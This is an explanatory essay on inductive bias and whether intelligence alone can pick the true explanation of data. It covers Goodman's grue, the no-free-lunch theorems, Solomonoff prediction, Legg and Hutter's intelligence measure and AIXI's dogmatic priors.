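# Intelligence, inductive bias and the choice between rival explanations of the same data

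## The question, and why observations alone cannot settle it

Inductive inference is the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. A doctor takes it in moving from past patients to the next one, and so does a computer program that learns to sort photographs. In machine learning, this is usually called generalisation. A learner is any system that forms predictions from data, and it generalises correctly when it gives right answers on cases that were not in its training data. The difficulty, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume in the eighteenth century, is that a finite body of data fits many rules that give different predictions for unobserved cases.

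When a learner predicts new cases correctly, it may be because the learner is intelligent enough to have worked out what produced the data. Its success may instead come from its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit its data. In that case, the learner started with preferences that suited the world it was in, and an equally intelligent learner with different preferences would have gone wrong on the same evidence.

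### The claim and its three readings

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made the case for intelligence in a March 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that language models might match human performance but never surpass it, Sutskever disagreed. He said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...".

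He reasoned that to compress the statistical regularities in text, a system has to understand what in the world produces them. Because people wrote the text, he thought a system could deduce their thoughts, feelings and ideas from next-token prediction. It could then guess, to what he called "a pretty decent degree", how a person with far greater mental ability than anyone alive would act.

This can be read as three claims of increasing strength. Suppose a learner receives ten years of records from one house, showing how a barometer's needle moved each evening and whether it rained the next day. The weakest claim is that capability leads to correct prediction on similar data. The learner forecasts the eleventh year well from the same instrument in the same house, and the rule "a falling needle brings rain" is enough for that. A stronger claim is that capability leads to correct prediction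 under changed conditions, where the test cases come from a different source than the training data or someone has intervened on the system. If a child pushes the needle down by hand, a learner using the rule will forecast rain for no good reason. The strongest claim is that the learner's latent theory, its account of the unobserved causes that produce the observations, will be the true one. In this example, the true theory is that air pressure moves the needle and affects the weather. Even perfect forecasts that account for children pushing the needle would not show that the learner has this theory, because it could make them from a long list of exceptions (such as ignoring the needle if a hand has touched it) without any notion of air pressure.

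Sutskever's remark involves all of these. Ordinary next-token prediction concerns similar data. Predicting an imagined person of superior ability means predicting under changed conditions, since no such person wrote any of the training text. "Underlying reality" refers to the latent theory. He infers understanding from accurate prediction, and that inference is safe only if no false theory would predict the text equally well.

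A false theory can fit the data as well as the true one in two ways. It may agree with the true theory on all the data so far but make different predictions later, like the rule about needles before the child arrives. More data, or data of a new kind, can expose a theory like this. Or it may be observationally equivalent to the true theory, meaning that both give the same probability to every observation the learner could receive. No amount of data can rule out an observationally equivalent theory, and a learner that holds one will never predict worse than if it held the true theory. This matters less to someone who only wants forecasts than to someone who wants to know what the learner believes about the world.

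### Three meanings of intelligence

The claim also depends on what "intelligent" means. If it means successful at prediction, then intelligent learners predict similar data correctly by definition, and the modest reading explains nothing. This definition leaves open whether they would still succeed under changed conditions, and whether their success comes from a true theory.

Intelligence may instead mean computing power spent on searching through theories. A stronger system can examine more theories, and more complicated ones, so one might expect the true theory to be among them. In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths tested a version of this expectation, that a better learner is one that can consider a richer set of hypotheses. He generated noisy points from a quadratic curve and gave them to three learning algorithms, each of which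 picked the curve with the smallest squared error. The algorithms differed only in the curves they could choose from, which were straight lines for the first, quadratics for the second and eighth-degree polynomials for the third. Each set contained the one before it, because a straight line is a quadratic with its squared coefficient set to zero, and a quadratic is an eighth-degree polynomial with its higher coefficients set to zero.

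The richest set fitted the ten points best and generalised worse than the quadratics did. Griffiths repeated the exercise with 100 fresh samples of ten points and looked at how the fitted curves varied. The straight lines stayed much the same from sample to sample but were wrong on average. The eighth-degree curves averaged out close to the truth, while any single one could be far from it, because it had bent itself to the noise. A formula from statistics accounts for the pattern:

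expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias in this formula is the gap between the true curve and the learner's average prediction. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to the next. This statistical bias measures error and depends on the true curve, whereas an inductive bias is a disposition the learner has regardless of the truth. A richer set of hypotheses lowers the bias and raises the variance. When each sample had 100 points instead of ten, the variance of the eighth-degree curves shrank until the extra richness did little harm.

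So a wider search helps when the truth lies outside the smaller set, and it does little harm when data are plentiful. The harm in this example came from noise. A cleverer searcher would discount the wilder curves, but it would do so by applying a preference between curves, and that preference would explain its better choice. Search alone finds the theories that fit the data. A better search finds more of them, including false ones, and gives no reason to choose one over another.

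Intelligence can also mean efficiency in learning from little data, which is close to the definition that the AI researcher François Chollet has defended. Speaking again to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, in November 2025, Sutskever said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and contrasted that student with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Asked which student will have the better career, Patel chose the second, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever presented the gap between models and people as obvious and gave no measurement of it.

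In the same conversation, Sutskever discussed why people learn so efficiently. He allowed that evolution may have given them a strong prior, a set of built-in expectations, for seeing and moving. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours partly because vision is already in place. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He took this to suggest that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

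That argument counts against a complicated prior made for particular subjects, but it does not remove the need for inductive bias. A general principle of learning that lets a few examples suffice must still favour some generalisations over others that fit those examples. Griffiths reaches the same point from statistics, arguing that when data are scarce, accurate generalisation requires inductive biases that match the problem. If intelligence means efficient learning, then intelligence and bias are not fully opposed, because a suitable bias is part of what makes a learner efficient. Whether intelligence finds the truth therefore depends on what intelligence means. If it means success at prediction, the answer on similar data is yes by definition. If it means computing power, the answer is no, unless a good preference guides the search. If it means efficiency, the answer is yes only over the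 range of problems that the learner's preferences suit.

### Why fitting the data never selects one generalisation

The standard definition of inductive bias comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. In 1980, in a sentence that Gordon and desJardins quote, he used "bias" to mean "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict agreement with the training examples. The definition is deliberately broad and includes a preference for short formulas, a limit on the curves a program can represent, and the order in which the program tries them.

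Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias* reports a second definition from Mitchell's later textbook, in which a learning algorithm's bias is the set of assumptions one must add to the data to deduce the algorithm's outputs. For example, someone sees one white swan and predicts that the next will be white. Nothing about the first swan entails this, but the prediction follows if we add the premise that all swans have the same colour. That premise, or another that also makes the prediction follow, is the bias.

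Yudkowsky then extends the idea to probabilities, with an example that shows how much the added assumptions matter. An urn holds ten balls. Somebody draws three without putting them back, and all three are red. How likely is the fourth ball drawn to be red?

If the urn began with five red and five white balls, two of the seven that remain are red, so the probability that the next ball is red is 2/7. Suppose instead that someone chose a number between 0 and 1 at random and then made each ball red with that probability. The three red balls are now evidence that the number was high, and the answer rises to 4/5. If a monkey tossed in the balls one at a time, each with a known one-in-four chance of being red, the answer is 1/4, as it was before anyone drew a ball. Each learner reasons correctly from its own assumptions, yet the same three draws lead the first to lower its expectation of red, the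 second to raise it, and the third to leave it unchanged.

More observations rule out particular rivals, but others take their place, so the need for such assumptions remains. The series 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each term doubles the last, and with 14 if the nth term is n² − n + 2. A fourth term would refute at least one of these rules and leave indefinitely many that fit all four terms. Larry Muhlstein gives the general argument in *The Relativity of Induction* (2020). A computer program can print any finite record of observations, followed by any continuation that a program could generate. Such a program is a hypothesis that fits everything observed and predicts the chosen continuation. The same construction works after each new observation.

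Such hypotheses look contrived, and any sensible learner ignores them. But they fit the data perfectly, so poor fit cannot be what makes them contrived.

### Goodman's grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes his definition. Given a time t, the word "grue" applies to a thing examined before t if it is green, and to any other thing if it is blue. If t has not yet come and every emerald examined so far is green, then every one of them is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same number of supporting instances, but the first emerald dug up after t will be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

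The usual objection to "grue", that it is an artificial word with a date hidden in it, holds only for someone who starts with "green" and "blue". Goodman showed this with a companion word, "bleen", for things examined before t that are blue and other things that are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue for things examined before t and bleen for everything else, so for that speaker "green" is the word with a date in it. An appeal to simplicity has the same problem, because what is short to state in one language may be long in another.

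Goodman's example shows that past observations fit many patterns, which lead to incompatible predictions about the future. Induction therefore requires more than the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Even if nature were guaranteed to be regular, a learner would still have to know which regularities the guarantee covers. Goodman tried to separate "projectable" predicates, those suitable for extending to new cases, from the rest.

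Formal learning theory, a branch of philosophy and computer science that studies which methods eventually reach the truth, offers a different solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two policies for the emerald hunter. The natural policy conjectures that all emeralds are green until a blue one appears, then switches to the matching grue hypothesis. The gruesome policy always conjectures that the colour is about to change. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or they are grue for some critical time. If they are all green, the natural policy is right from the start. If they are grue, it makes a wrong prediction at the critical time, corrects itself and is right from then on. The natural policy therefore reaches the truth in every case, whereas the gruesome policy fails if all emeralds are green, because it keeps predicting a change that never comes. This argument doesn't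 assume that green is a better predicate than grue, so speakers of grue and bleen would have to accept it too.

This is a gain, but the result only concerns where a policy ends up. It gives no assurance at any particular moment that the current conjecture is right. The result also depends on the list of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, with other lists, the same analysis recommends projecting grue from a sample of green emeralds. Someone has to supply the list, and it works as an inductive bias in Mitchell's sense.

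The method is also limited to what a learner could observe. In a parallel example about ravens, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that some nonblack ravens might stay hidden forever, but replies that "all ravens are black" would then at least get the observations right. That is enough for a forecaster, but not for someone who wants a true latent theory, because the hypothesis would still be false.

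### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer formalized this problem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates their results with bowls of oatmeal, and changing the numbers slightly gives an example that can be checked by hand. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight possible bowls. Suppose these features fully determine whether a bowl is tasty (T) or not (N). A learner has tried five of the eight and disliked them all. Each of the other three could be T or N, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them, and all eight are consistent with the five bowls already tried.

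Three predictors each forecast the next three bowls of oatmeal. The extrapolator predicts N, N, N, continuing the run of bad bowls. The contrarian predicts T, T, T, and the third predicts N, N, T. The table shows how many of the three bowls each predictor gets right in each possible world.

| True labels of the three untried bowls | Extrapolator (N, N, N) | Contrarian (T, T, T) | Mixed (N, N, T) |
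|---|---|---|---|
| N, N, N | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| N, N, T | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| N, T, N | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| N, T, T | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| T, N, N | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| T, N, T | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| T, T, N | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| T, T, T | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each column sums to 12, an average of 1.5 correct guesses across the eight worlds. This is because each of the three bowls is tasty in four worlds and not tasty in the other four, so either guess about a bowl is right half the time, and three guesses average 1.5 correct. Any fourth predictor would have the same average, whether it flipped a coin or ran on the largest computer in existence.

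A version for sequences is closer to next-token prediction. Three mornings have eight possible histories of tasty and not tasty. A predictor is a rule that guesses each morning's result from the mornings before it, and there are 128 possible predictors. Each one makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. The general theorem, which covers noisy labels and any finite number of possible inputs, is that every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on cases outside its training data when averaged evenly over all possible worlds.

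Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In cross-validation, a standard procedure, the researcher holds back part of the data, tests several candidate methods on it and keeps the best. Wolpert concluded that this procedure has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which would keep the worst method.

### What the average proves

This conclusion depends on averaging over all eight labellings with equal weight, which treats each untried bowl as a fresh toss of a fair coin, whatever the other bowls were like. Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that this describes a random universe in which learning is impossible, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that the equivalence of all learners in such a universe is hardly significant. The even weighting is also far from neutral. Over infinite sequences of two outcomes, it gives probability 1 to the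 set of sequences that no computer program could generate and in which each outcome occurs half the time, so someone who adopts it is certain in advance that the world follows no computable law. Yudkowsky's monkey is a similar case. It assumes that every draw is independent, with a chance it already knows, so it never changes its forecast, however many balls it sees.

Wolpert anticipated this objection. He denied claiming that algorithms do equally well in practice, and agreed that the real world probably has an uneven distribution, which is why some of them do better. But he argued that a change of weights could favour any algorithm as easily as any other, and that averaging over the possible weightings makes the algorithms tie again. Anyone who defends a method would then have to show that the actual weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that an even average over weightings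 needs a justification as much as an even average over worlds did. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of a learning problem's objective chance of arising. On their view, Wolpert has to defend his uniform distribution, and he has not done so. They seem right, since the averages in the table above are equal because of how its rows are weighted, and nobody has given a reason to think that those weights match the real world.

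A weaker result holds without any averaging. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state it for "data-only" algorithms, meaning fixed rules that turn data into conclusions. Every such algorithm does badly in some situation where another data-only algorithm does well. In a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, the learner receives at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs. Every learner then has an expected error above one quarter in some situation where another learner makes no errors.

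Hilary Putnam had already found an instance in 1963, for sequence prediction. Given any computable rule that guesses the next symbol from the earlier ones, one can build a sequence of zeros and ones by always writing the symbol the rule does not guess. The rule is wrong at every step, but the sequence is still computable, because a different program can predict it perfectly by running the rule and reversing each guess.

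Putnam's construction works against any computable predictor, however intelligent. Earlier experience does not provide an escape, because everything the predictor learned before counts as data, and the rule that leads from its whole history to its next guess is again a data-only rule. Greater capability can make a learner succeed in more situations, and in some settings there are better and better learners without end, but it cannot make one succeed wherever success is possible. Some inductive bias is therefore unavoidable. The theorem has no bearing on how well a given bias does in the actual world, and in most of daily life extrapolators beat contrarians by a wide margin.

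### Justification relative to a model

Hume argued that this record of success cannot show that the world suits extrapolation, because that inference is itself an extrapolation from past to future and assumes what it is meant to show. He also argued that logic alone cannot show that induction will work, and the no-free-lunch results correspond to this second argument. Together, the two arguments seem to leave every learner without a justification.

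Sterkenburg and Grünwald resist the conclusion by questioning what needs justifying. Hume supposed that all inductive reasoning rests on one principle, the uniformity of nature. The philosopher Elliott Sober answered that this confuses the claim that every induction needs some assumption with the claim that all inductions need the same one. A chemist who measures one pure sample and generalises to the rest relies on a belief about chemical samples and needs no belief about the universe as a whole.

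They apply the point to machine learning. Many standard methods take a model as well as data, so they are not data-only rules. A model here is a set of hypotheses that the user puts forward as candidates. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the hypothesis in the model with the fewest errors on the training data, so the instruction is incomplete without a model. Bayesian learning needs a prior probability distribution over hypotheses. The inductive bias is then an explicit input chosen by the user, and one can ask how well the method does given that choice.

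Learning theory has positive answers here. Under weak conditions on the model, one can choose the prior so that the Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate around the true distribution as data come in, whichever distribution in the model that is. The learner's expected error then approaches what it would have been had it known the truth from the beginning. No such guarantee holds for a method that picks the hypothesis with the highest expected error. In this sense cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation, which is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. A later paper, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), explains the limit of this reply, which is that methods can be justified relative to a model but no model is justified absolutely. A preference for simple hypotheses can likewise be justified relative to a model, but no theorem justifies it in all circumstances.

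The reply answers Wolpert, but it gives less help to someone who hopes that intelligence will find the true cause, because its guarantee holds only "if the truth is in the model". Muhlstein observes that a learner that gives the true hypothesis zero probability can never correct this mistake, however much data it receives. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also concede that local assumptions need support from further inductions, which have their own assumptions, and they do not claim to have stopped this regress. Moreover, the Bayesian learner converges on the distribution of labels given inputs, so the data cannot change the relative probability of two latent theories that imply the same distribution.

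Large neural networks fit the scheme awkwardly. They don't start with a short list of hypotheses, and they can represent so many functions that being one of them guarantees very little about a function. Their effective bias comes from the architecture and the training procedure, which lead them to some of the functions that fit the data before others. Experimenters have measured part of this bias as a tendency towards simple functions. Whether that tendency suits the world has to be tested on networks and their data, and can't be inferred from a network's size.

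## What a mathematically ideal predictor assumes

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's guarantees hold only if the truth is among the learner's initial hypotheses. An obvious response is to include every hypothesis. In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, described a predictor whose hypotheses are all the programs that a computer can run. It has unlimited time and memory, so if intelligence means the power to search through theories, no learner could be more intelligent. If that power were enough to find the true cause, Solomonoff's predictor would find it.

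### Every program, weighted by its length

The observations form a sequence of zeros and ones, and the predictor assigns a probability to the next digit. This setup is broad because text, barometer readings and webcam images can all be coded as zeros and ones.

The ideal predictor uses a programming language in which any program can be written. It gives each program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance that n tosses of a fair coin would spell it out, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then removes the programs whose output contradicts the digits observed so far. The probability that the next digit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs printing 1 next.

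Suppose the data so far are 0101, and consider three invented programs. The data rule out an 8-bit program that prints zeros forever, but fit both a 10-bit program that repeats 01 and a 14-bit program that prints 0101 and then ones forever. The two programs that fit have weights of 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, a ratio of 16 to 1. If no other programs remained, the next digit would be 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. A 0 would rule out the 14-bit program too.

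The full predictor does this for infinitely many programs at once. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes the weight behind an observed string x as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x. The probability that digit b comes next is M(xb) divided by M(x). Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than one, and Hutter rescales them.

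The source of the data, μ, may involve chance, as a coin does. Its description length, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. A fair coin has a very short description, even though a million tosses of it almost certainly do not. For any computable μ, M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability of x under μ, up to a constant factor, so the predictor never rules out a computable source in advance.

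Nobody can run this predictor, because some programs never print another digit and no general method can identify them all. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that a computer can produce approximations that converge to the right probabilities, but there is no way to compute how close they are at any stage. Adding a computable rule for when to stop and use the current approximation produces an ordinary computable predictor, which Putnam's construction defeats like any other. Solomonoff's predictor escapes that construction only because it is incomputable. Some researchers nevertheless treat it as an ideal that neural networks approximate.

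### A limit on the total error

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his predictor learns quickly if a computable source produces the data. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability for the next digit and the true one, and square it. Average this over the sequences the source might produce, and add up the results over all steps, without end. Hutter gives the bound for binary sequences as

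total expected squared error < (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

leaving aside a constant that depends on the programming language. For a source with a description length of 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text, the limit is 0.3466 × 1,000, or about 347. An error of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the total. In an infinite sequence, then, the predictor is off by 0.1 or more on fewer than about 34,700 digits on average. (Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) has a limit twice as large, because it adds up the errors for both possible digits.)

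The proof starts from the fact that M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the true probability of x. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to M(x) is therefore at most K(μ) × ln 2, however long x is. This logarithm is a sum of contributions from each digit, so the expected total of those contributions is also at most K(μ) × ln 2. Finally, the squared error on each digit is at most half that digit's expected contribution.

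When the source involves no chance, a simpler argument shows why the errors eventually stop. If the predictor always picks the digit with more weight behind it, each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because that weight was on the wrong digit. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program's 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is never eliminated, so the predictor can make at most 1,000 errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the general result that, for any computable sequence, the number of errors is at most the sequence's description length.

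Real data often follow a rule only in part. In a sequence such as 00 11 00 00 11, every second digit repeats the one before it, but the other digits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the predictor's chance of error on the repeated digits still falls to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove that for some computable patterns of this kind the errors add up without limit. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but the bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. Solomonoff's original bound grows only in proportion to that length, so the guarantee is much weaker when the predictor can explain only part of the data.

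### What the bound leaves open

These are strong results for prediction on similar data, since they cover every source that a computer could simulate. They are weaker when data are short. If the source's description is longer than the record, the predictor may be wrong at every step without exceeding its error limit. The bound also doesn't restrict how late errors can occur. In the barometer example, the predictor could follow the needle for ten years and still forecast rain the first time a child pushes the needle down. If the child keeps doing it, the limit on total error means the predictor must eventually learn. But the bound doesn't guarantee a correct forecast in the first changed case, which may be the one that matters.

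The bound does not concern the true latent theory. Suppose that two programs, one 100 bits long and the other 120, print the same digits forever, which makes them observationally equivalent. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 2⁻¹²⁰, so the predictor favours the shorter by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. No observation can rule out one without the other, so these odds never change. If the longer program describes how the world really works, the predictor forecasts perfectly but favours the wrong theory. The theory of identifiability addresses whether unlimited data could separate two hidden causes, which depends on the causes and the kind of data.

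The odds on the hidden cause also depend on the programming language, and a change of language that hardly affects prediction can reverse them. Suppose that in a new language the single digit 0 stands for the whole 120-bit program, and a 1 followed by any program from the old language runs that program as before. The 120-bit program is now 1 bit long and its rival is 101 bits, so the odds become 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the formerly longer program. Every other program grows by only one bit, which raises the error bound by about 0.35.

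The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. One language can run programs written in another if it first loads a translator, so description lengths in the two differ by at most a constant. For this reason, Solomonoff's predictor still succeeds in the long run. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that it does so even with terrible choices of language. But the constant can be arbitrarily large. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), the philosopher Kevin Kelly points out that one can reverse any number of simplicity rankings by choosing a suitable machine. He finds it hard to see how conventions about reading symbols could explain why short theories would be true of particles or galaxies.

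Kelly finds that the way data are encoded for the learner is similarly arbitrary. If a laboratory's instruments record green as 0 and blue as 1, an unbroken run of green emeralds produces a simple string of zeros. If they instead record Goodman's grue as 0 and bleen as 1, the grue hypothesis predicts the string of zeros. The predictor receives only the string, so the instruments' designer has already supplied part of its inductive bias.

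### When different priors come to agree

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when enough evidence makes the starting weights irrelevant to forecasts. Suppose two people have different prior probabilities, and the second gives a positive probability to every event that the first does. Then the first person should be certain that, as both observe the same data, the second person's forecasts will approach their own. Rathmanner and Hutter note that this applies to forecasts of the whole infinite future as well as the next observation.

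Without this condition, two learners may never agree. In an endless version of Yudkowsky's urn, a learner certain that the chance of red is one in four gives probability zero to half of all draws being red in the long run. If half of them are red, that learner will never agree with one who allowed for that possibility. Two Solomonoff predictors with different languages meet the condition because each gives some weight to everything the other considers. On data from any computable source, both converge on the source's probabilities, so their predictions also converge with each other.

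Even so, Sterkenburg notes that for any two such predictors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge, although a computable source has zero probability of producing one. Defenders of the method answer the worry about the choice of language by saying that the priors converge, and the worry about incomputability by saying that computers can approximate them. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth argues that these answers conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge.

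The theorem also concerns events that the two people could observe. Someone who favours the 100-bit program and someone who favours the 120-bit one already agree on all such events, so more data cannot bring them any closer.

### Whether the predictor vindicates Occam's razor

Solomonoff's predictor favours short programs, and it provably succeeds on every computable source. Many writers have combined these facts to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) sets out the argument and rejects it.

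He relies on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, which shows that two classes of predictors are the same. The first class contains all the Solomonoff predictors, one for each suitable universal machine. The second contains all the Bayesian predictors that spread their prior over every "effective" source, meaning every source whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with the prior itself effective too. Choosing a programming language therefore means choosing a prior, and talking about short programs is one way to describe that choice.

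Any Bayesian predictor succeeds if its prior gives the true source positive weight. Its error bound depends on that weight, which need not be related to the source's length. A prior that put half its weight on our 1,000-bit source would have a bound of 0.35 for it instead of 347. On Sterkenburg's analysis, then, the reliability comes from assuming that the source is effective and giving every effective source some weight. The argument shows that a predictor making this assumption succeeds when the assumption is true, whether or not it favors simple sources.

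The weights must add up to no more than one, so with infinitely many theories, almost all of them must get tiny weights. A defender of the razor can reply that this makes some ordering unavoidable and that length is a natural choice, but many other orderings meet the same requirement. Kelly similarly argues that a learner biased towards simple theories usually reaches the truth in the end, but so does a learner with almost any other bias, because the data eventually outweigh the bias. He compares defending simplicity on these grounds to claiming that "a flat tire helps you get to work because you can fix it".

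Kelly also argues that, because of the trade-off between bias and variance that Griffiths illustrated, someone given a complicated true theory might forecast better with a simpler, false one when data are scarce. His own defence of the razor is that it minimises the number of times an inquirer changes their mind before reaching the truth. He says this defence works for choosing among standard families of statistical models but fails for inferring arbitrary computable functions, which is the kind of problem Solomonoff's predictor faces.

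In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) argues that preferring short hypotheses is wrong. He calls a hypothesis weaker if it is compatible with more possible statements. He proves that choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the data gives the best chance of generalising, and in experiments on binary arithmetic it generalised at between 1.1 and 5 times the rate of choosing the shortest. His proof assumes that every task in his formal language is equally likely. Like Wolpert's even weighting, this assumption needs a justification, so the proof replaces one inductive bias with another. The experiments still show that the shortest description isn't always the best guide in practice.

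### A measure of intelligence with the bias built in

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence for any agent whatever, and their definition bears directly on whether intelligence can be separated from inductive bias. An agent takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* they define its intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

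Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is Solomonoff's weighting again. A given reward in an environment with a 10-bit description adds 1,024 times as much to the agent's score as the same reward in an environment with a 20-bit description.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) explain that they chose the weighting deliberately. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers gives 58. Test designers count 10 as correct because they consider using Occam's razor part of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter agree.

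Legg and Hutter accept that Occam's razor can lead an agent badly wrong. In one example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no, but doesn't know that saying yes in the thirteenth round means being shot. Legg and Hutter say that yes is still the intelligent answer in that round, and that a dim player who says no survives by luck. On their definition, a highly intelligent agent does well on average across simple environments, so its score gives much less reason to expect success if the actual world is complex.

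The score also inherits the dependence on language. Leike and Hutter show how a bad prior can trap AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter proposed, which uses a prior like Solomonoff's to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, there is a possible environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call the zero-reward outcome hell, and they call a prior "dogmatic" if it puts most of its weight on such an environment.

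Suppose the prior favours this environment over the ordinary mixture of environments by 100 to 1. While the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so the odds don't change. Departing from the policy has an expected reward of at most 1/101, even if the ordinary mixture would then give the maximum reward of 1. The agent therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so. If the policy is to predict binary digits and it gets only every third one right, the agent still follows it and earns an average reward of about one third, less than someone guessing by coin toss would earn.

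The language that produces this prior can be close to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that, when the threshold is 0.01, it needs at most seven extra bits to run the ordinary language's programs. Seven bits would add only about 2.4 to a passive predictor's bound on squared error. The agent does much worse because its false belief prevents it from running the one experiment that would refute that belief. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but may never learn the results of those it avoids, so its predictions may fail under changed conditions.

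This AIXI comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence when scored with a different language, and an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the highest when the language suits it. Leike and Hutter regard the languages they constructed as unnatural, but they know of no accepted test of naturalness, and Markus Müller's attempt to derive one from how easily machines simulate each other failed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the finding that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. More exploration helps, and the paper mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it for a while. But exploring can be dangerous, because an agent that tries everything will sooner or later try something it cannot undo.

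### General relativity from a falling apple

Yudkowsky once wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. The essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, quotes and disputes this claim.

Taken literally, the claim is about considering a theory, not having the evidence to prefer it. It is true of Solomonoff's predictor but unremarkable, because the predictor's hypotheses include every computable theory, including general relativity, before the first frame. Preferring one theory to another requires evidence. If one theory's description is 50 bits longer than a rival's, the data must be 2⁵⁰ times as probable under the longer theory for the two theories to be equally probable.

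Three frames give three positions of the apple, from which one can calculate two speeds and one acceleration for a theory of gravity to explain. But near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, so over a one-metre fall they disagree by about a nanometre, which no webcam can detect. The frames therefore barely change the prior odds between the two theories. Both theories also compete with much simpler hypotheses, such as a rule that a red patch moves down the image by a growing number of pixels each frame.

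The essay adds that three images would not even establish that the world has three dimensions, since inferring depth from the changing patterns on an apple requires knowing how light behaves. It compares this to a person with three siblings who says that the first is male and the second female. The listener can't deduce the sex of the third, however intelligent they are.

In Yudkowsky's defence, the frames contain a lot of information, but almost none of it favours relativity over Newton. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes about 7.4 million bits, far more than a statement of Einstein's equations would need. Most of those bits describe the light, the background and the texture of the apple's skin. A bent blade of grass, which Yudkowsky thought might be enough by itself, has the same problem.

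The author's main objection is that even if the images contained enough information, finding the theory would take many computational steps, each building on earlier ones. The author compares this to the travelling salesman problem, where a map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through a few hundred cities, yet checking every route would outlast the universe. The author admits that the analogy is loose, because nobody has stated the problem of discovering gravity precisely enough to count its steps. This part of the objection is therefore a conjecture about real machines, and it doesn't affect Solomonoff's predictor, which has unlimited time.

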